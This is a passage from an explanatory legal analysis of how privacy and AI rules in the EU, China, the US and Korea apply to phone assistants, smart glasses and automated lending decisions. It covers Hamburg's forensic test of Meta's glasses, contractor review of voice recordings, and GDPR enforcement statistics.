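In December 2025 ByteDance's Doubao assistant appeared on the Nubia M153 phone with a system permission that Android normally reserves for the manufacturer's own components. The permission let the assistant read the screen and simulate taps in any app. WeChat and some banking apps blocked it, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. The Doubao team replied that users had to authorise the permission and that the assistant would not carry out payments or identity checks. TMTPost's *AI Assistant "Doubao" to Tighten Rules on Automated Smartphone Operations* (2025) reports that the team soon announced further limits on the assistant's use of financial apps, some games and schemes that pay people for activity.

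An assistant that reads the screen undermines the permission system, because it can read the user's contacts there even when an app has been refused access to them. WeChat and the banks could block the assistant in their own apps, but their commercial reasons for doing so may not match their users' interests.

Chinese regulators have since addressed both permissions and agents. A draft regulation of January 2026 would require the operating system to show a consent pop-up when an app requests the location, microphone, camera or call logs. People could limit access by time, frequency or precision, depending on the permission, according to China Daily's *Draft proposes apps get clear consent for data usage*. These pop-ups would be more informative than a simple "Allow", but a screen-reading assistant could see much of the same information without requesting those permissions.

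Caixin Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) reports that three government bodies issued guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. The guidelines set a target of 70% adoption in smart devices by 2027, alongside security safeguards and common standards. Zhao (2026), in *China's new AI rules*, describes a shift in July towards detailed, risk-based rules on AI ethics, agents and human-like chatbots. The government is therefore promoting phone agents while regulating them. Article 24 remains the main source of individual rights against the agents' decisions.

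### The lending and photo examples under each law

The table assumes that the lender's model refuses applicants without human involvement, and that the face templates never leave the owner's phone.

| Law | Instant loan refusals | Face grouping on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Allowed on most legal bases; the applicant can demand an explanation and a human review | Owner exempt; phone maker's position unsettled |
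| US federal law | Applicant can obtain reasons but not a human review | No general rule |
| California | Notice, access and an opt-out or human appeal from January 2027, but financial data are largely exempt | Not a significant decision |
| Illinois | BIPA does not apply because the lender uses no biometric data | Outside BIPA if the maker has no control over the templates |
| South Korea | Explanation or review; no right to refuse if the lender relies on consent or contract | Not an automated decision; phone maker's position unsettled |
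| China | Explanation and a right to refuse; separate consent for account and location data | Owner exempt; phone maker's position unsettled |

If the lender moved its model onto applicants' phones and received only the scores, the middle column would stay the same.

Cloud backup could change the entries in the right-hand column. If the maker stored readable templates on its own servers, people in Illinois could allege the control over their data that was missing from the complaint against Samsung. In the UK, as in the EU, the maker would be at least a processor. In China, if the facial recognition rules cover a gallery app, the maker would need separate consent from everyone in the pictures, including guests it has no way to contact.

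## How the rules are enforced on devices and apps

If the owner in the assistant example lives in Hamburg and suspects that her phone sends the server far more messages than a question about holiday dates requires, she can complain to a data protection authority free of charge or sue the phone maker, alone or through an organisation. Either way, someone has to find out what the phone sent, which is often the hardest part because the maker controls the device.

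### From complaint to remedy

Under Article 77 of the GDPR, the owner can complain to the authority where she lives, where she works or where the breach happened. She can take the authority to court to challenge its decision, or if it doesn't inform her of the progress or outcome of her complaint within three months.

A phone owner's complaint to the Hamburg data protection authority will probably be passed to an authority in another country. When a company processes data across EU borders, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment takes the lead. Apple, Google and Meta have theirs in Ireland, so complaints about them go to the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC). The DPC investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the DPC rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the dispute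 with a binding decision. The DPC then addresses the final decision to the company. If the authorities reject the complaint, the Hamburg authority issues the rejection so that the owner can contest it in a German court.

Many of these disputes end up before the EU courts. According to *Clarity in action*, the EDPB's annual report for 2025, the board was a party to 15 cases there that year and had a total budget of €8.8 million. Meta and its subsidiary WhatsApp had brought nine of the cases, and the DPC had brought three. From April 2027, a new EU regulation will normally give the lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision.

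In urgent cases, an authority can act alone and take measures on its own territory for up to three months. The terminal equipment rule is outside the lead authority system, which is why the CNIL could fine Apple on its own over advertising identifiers. A company without an establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so it has to deal with each national authority separately.

Authorities can demand information, inspect premises and equipment, issue reprimands, order a company to comply or erase data, and restrict or ban processing. Breaches of the duties on design, security and impact assessments carry fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These limits double for breaches of the data protection principles, the rules on legal bases and people's rights, including Article 22. A phone maker with a turnover of €300 billion could in theory face a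 fine of €12 billion. An order may hurt it more than a fine, since a ban on sending other people's messages to its servers would force it to rebuild the assistant.

The state keeps the fine, so a device owner who wants compensation has to claim damages under Article 82 of the GDPR. The Court of Justice requires no minimum level of harm, but she must prove that the breach damaged her. In November 2024, in a case about data scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of one's data is itself damage, and suggested about €100. Few people would sue for that. Under the EU's Representative Actions Directive, approved organisations can seek injunctions or compensation for many consumers at once. A claim for a million owners at €100 each would come to €100 million.

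### How Hamburg tested Meta's glasses

Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, began examining the Ray-Ban Meta glasses in summer 2025, after press coverage and information from the DPC. According to its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, the authority bought two pairs, tried them in its laboratory and in everyday situations, and had forensic specialists open one. A 53-page report followed on 10 September 2026, and PPC Land (2026) describes it in detail.

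The investigators learned little from the teardown. They found the memory chip but could not read it, because it had no accessible contacts and did not fit standard adapters. They learned more by installing the phone app that controls the glasses on a Google Pixel 7. The app encrypted most of its traffic to Meta's servers, but the investigators could read one diagnostic channel, through which the app sent the phone's model, its software versions and a persistent identifier at every synchronisation.

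The phone held a log of voice commands with the text of the AI's answers, and a database with tables named "face" and "face_group", among others. The tables were empty, and tests detected no active facial recognition. In June 2026, however, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and WIRED had reported that the software could recognise people the glasses had seen before if someone triggered the function manually. Meta changed the software later that month. Both findings can be true, because such a test covers only one version of a product at one time.

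The investigators also sent access requests through Meta's account pages and tried to delete what the app had stored. Until an update in spring 2026, users could not delete all their chats at once. Even after the update, the same queries remained in a separate voice log in another menu. Withdrawing consent to the storage of voice recordings stopped new ones but did not delete old ones.

The investigators found that the light meant to warn bystanders was practically invisible outdoors or in sunlight, and useful only to people standing close and looking straight at the glasses. When the wearer asks the AI about the surroundings, the light glows dimly on the first generation and stays off on the second. Meta says that the camera stops working if somebody covers the light, but the investigators found ways round this, partly because the glasses check for a cover only when a video starts. Nicolaus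 (2026), in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen*, points out that the authority did not say from what distances and angles it had judged the light, which weakens this evidence.

#### The legal findings

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) treats the wearer of smart glasses as a controller whenever the glasses record identifiable strangers in public, relying on *Ryneš*, *Lindqvist* and *Buivids*. Consent is possible in theory, but people must learn who is filming them and why at the moment of recording, as the Court of Justice held in 2025 in a case about body cameras on Swedish public transport. A faint light on the glasses does not tell them this, so wearers would have to announce the recording or wear a sign. Legitimate interests will usually fail as a legal basis too. The authority leaves open an exception for blind and partially sighted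 wearers, who may need the camera to find their way, but wants each case assessed.

The HmbBfDI goes further on AI training. Meta trains its models on European users' conversations with its AI unless they object. In the authority's view, a wearer who has not objected loses the household exemption, because Meta uses the recordings for its own purposes, outside the wearer's private life. The wearer and Meta then become joint controllers of the bystanders' data, and the authority concludes that neither has a legal basis for processing it. It says the Cologne ruling in Meta's favour is different because that case concerned registered users' public posts.

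The finding about Meta is much easier to accept than the one about the wearer. The shop in *Fashion ID* chose to install Facebook's button, whereas a wearer who leaves a default setting alone has decided very little. Still, the wearer chooses where to point the camera and can switch the training off. By the same reasoning, if the phone maker in the assistant example trained its models on requests by default, the owner who asked about holiday dates would share responsibility for her relatives' messages.

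#### What the authority could and could not order

The HmbBfDI could take action against wearers in Hamburg, since it regards them as controllers, but this would not change the product. It depends on the DPC for measures against Meta and planned to send it the report. The HmbBfDI's emergency power is a weak substitute for action by the DPC. In 2021 it used this power to ban Facebook for three months from using WhatsApp data in Germany for its own purposes, but the EDPB declined to make the ban permanent.

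The Federal Network Agency, Germany's telecoms regulator, decides on sales bans. German law forbids devices that look like everyday objects and are meant for secret recording. *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency used this ban in 2017 against a talking doll called Cayla. The agency has declined to apply the ban to the smart glasses because it considers their light, which measures only a few millimetres, visible enough. *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026) describes how a Hamburg authority disagrees.

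In August 2026 HateAid, an organisation that supports victims of online abuse, filed a criminal complaint in Frankfurt against Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and several retailers, and called for a sales ban (HateAid's *Big Brother is watching* (2026)). The electronics chain MediaMarktSaturn said it took the complaint seriously and that its suppliers must comply with the law, while the optician Mister Spex said it had received no formal notice, according to Notebookcheck's *Ray-Ban Meta glasses hit with a criminal complaint in Germany* (2026).

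In November the federation of German consumer organisations sued EssilorLuxottica, which makes Ray-Ban glasses, in Berlin and announced similar action against Meta. Geo News' *Meta, Ray-Ban face lawsuit in Germany over smart glasses* (2026) reports that neither company was immediately available for comment, and that manufacturers generally say the light on the glasses prevents unnoticed filming. The federation argues that the sellers do not tell buyers clearly enough that using the glasses may breach the GDPR. Such a claim may not require the seller to be a data controller, so it could apply to manufacturers that Article 25 of the GDPR does not cover.

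### What workers revealed about the cloud

Hamburg's tests stopped at the encrypted connection to Meta's servers. Most of what is known about what happens beyond that point has come from the people who work there.

On 27 February 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, working with Göteborgs-Posten, reported that human contractors had reviewed intimate recordings from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses (Milan, *Meta Ray-Ban*, 2026). Meta replied that contractors sometimes review what people share with its AI to improve it, and that the company first filters the material to protect privacy. *Meta Faces UK And US Investigations Over AI Smart Glasses Privacy Concerns* reports that the ICO made inquiries and that a federal class action followed in the United States. Members of the European Parliament asked the Commission for clarification (CW Pakistan, *EU Lawmakers Question Meta Over Privacy Risks Linked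 To AI Smart Glasses*, 2026).

The case resembles one involving Apple's voice assistant Siri in 2019. In July that year, a contractor told the Guardian that people checking Siri's quality regularly heard medical conversations, drug deals and couples having sex, often because Siri had activated by mistake. Apple said that reviewers heard fewer than 1% of daily requests and that the recordings were not linked to customers' accounts. It suspended the reviews within days, apologised, and later resumed them with its own employees and only for users who opted in.

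American users sued Apple, claiming that Siri had recorded them without consent and that advertisers had benefited. Apple denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $95 million in a settlement made public in January 2025. Users could claim up to $20 per device for up to five devices. Before legal fees, the fund could pay the full $20 for 4.75 million devices. The settlement equalled about nine hours of Apple's profit, based on the roughly $94 billion it earned in its previous financial year.

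In Europe, a former contractor asked data protection authorities in 2020 to act against Apple. This had not led to a fine by February 2025, when the French human rights league LDH filed a criminal complaint. Paris prosecutors opened an investigation that October. Apple says it has never sold Siri data or used it to build marketing profiles.

Hamburg's data protection authority acted faster against Google, opening urgent proceedings after a reviewer leaked Google Assistant recordings to the Belgian broadcaster VRT in 2019. Google agreed to pause human review across the EU for at least three months. It condemned the leak and said that reviewers heard about 0.2% of recordings. A sealed server would make this kind of review much harder, although a company could still ask users to volunteer recordings.

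### Asking Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek offers a chatbot app that sends users' questions to servers in China, which has no EU adequacy decision. DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU, so there was no lead authority. In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked the company to withdraw the app from German app stores, stop the transfers or meet the legal conditions for them. DeepSeek did not comply, and on 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act. Google said it was reviewing the notice, while Apple and DeepSeek did not immediately comment.

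An app store that receives a notice under Article 16 must examine it, make a decision and tell the sender, but it may decide to keep the app. It risks liability mainly if a careful operator could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Whether Chinese law undermines European users' rights is hard to judge without one, and Kamp's notice apparently did not lead Apple or Google to remove DeepSeek in the months that followed. Kamp could have fined DeepSeek instead, but collecting the money in China would have been difficult.

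Two other regulators achieved more by dealing with DeepSeek directly. In January 2025 Italy's authority asked the company about its data handling, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February after talks with the regulator. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' questions to a company in the ByteDance group. DeepSeek said it had ended those transfers. It revised its privacy policy and returned to the stores in April.

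Removing DeepSeek's app from a store leaves it on phones that already have it, and the chatbot's website remains available. Removal also doesn't affect DeepSeek's published models, which people can run on their own hardware without sending anything to China.

### What outsiders can verify on a locked phone

If a feature works in flight mode, its model can run on the phone, but the phone may still send a copy of the data once it is back online. Researchers can check for this by monitoring the phone's traffic, because the size, time and destination are visible even when the content is encrypted. If the phone sends nothing during a month of testing, the claim that data stay on it becomes much more credible. But phones constantly exchange data with their makers for updates and backups, so a few kilobytes of inferred interests would be easy to miss.

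Stored data are harder to inspect. Phone makers lock the operating system so that neither the owner nor an app can read another app's files. This protects people from thieves and spyware, but it also keeps out auditors. Researchers can unlock some Android phones, including Google's Pixels, but to inspect iPhones they mostly depend on security flaws or on special devices that Apple lends to selected researchers. Even a complete copy of the files may contain only embeddings and model weights, which make it hard to tell what the software has inferred about someone.

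Testing from outside avoids some of these problems. Chung and Badhe's test with a planted fact needs no access to the phone's files. The HmbBfDI's laboratory uses open-source tools to check smartphone apps and stores the test conditions so that staff can reconstruct them later. Repeating such a test after each update would show whether a finding still holds. Either approach can show that a phone didn't misuse data in the situations tested, but not that it never does.

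The manufacturer has the source code, the signing keys and the records of what each update changed. A data protection authority can demand these only from a controller or processor, so it cannot demand them from a manufacturer that is neither. The AI Act will partly fill this gap. Once its rules on high-risk systems apply in December 2027, the authorities that supervise those systems will be able to demand documentation from providers and, if testing is not enough, source code. These powers would not cover an assistant or photo search that is not high-risk. In Germany, the government's bill would give most of this supervision to the Federal Network Agency, according to the HmbBfDI, which objects to the agency supervising public bodies.

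### Counting Article 22 cases

Article 59 of the GDPR requires authorities to publish annual reports but not to count their decisions by article, so the available figures come from private collections. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gathered more than 70 court rulings, regulatory decisions and official opinions about automated decisions for a 2022 study. That is a small number for four years across Europe, and many concerned related questions, such as whether the company had a legal basis for processing the data.

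Two fines closely resemble the lending example. In May 2023 Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 after its software refused a credit card to a customer with a high income and a good credit record, and the bank would explain its scoring only in general terms. In September 2025 the HmbBfDI fined a financial company €492,000 because it had not properly explained automated refusals to applicants with good credit ratings. Both companies cooperated, which counted in their favour. These two fines, the two on Foodinho and the €2.5 million fine that Italy imposed on the delivery company Deliveroo in 2021 total about €10.9 million.

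The law firm DLA Piper put all GDPR fines up to January 2026 at €7.1 billion, so the five fines make up about 0.15% of the total. They are not a complete list, and the Italian fines also punished other breaches. Even so, automated decisions seem to have played a small part in enforcement by value. But the total is a poor guide to authorities' priorities, because the DPC alone accounts for about €4 billion, mostly from a few very large cases. The total also includes fines that have not been paid. By early 2026 the DPC had collected only about €20 million, because companies do not have to pay while they appeal.

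The way cases are classified also distorts the count. Hamburg imposed its fine for a failure to explain, which a database may list under the right of access instead of Article 22. If a regulator orders a company to add human review but does not fine it, the case may not appear in a list of fines. The figures do not measure how many companies changed their software because of *SCHUFA*, or how many broke the rules unnoticed. noyb calculated that only about 1.3% of cases before EU authorities between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine, but those cases include trivial and unfounded complaints.

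People rarely complain about a refusal if they don't know that software made it, so the number of cases depends partly on how well companies inform applicants. Calculating a useful rate would also require the number of automated decisions, which nobody publishes. The invented lender, with 480 refusals a day, would refuse 120,000 applications in 250 working days. If an authority found all of those refusals unlawful, they would probably appear in the statistics as one case.
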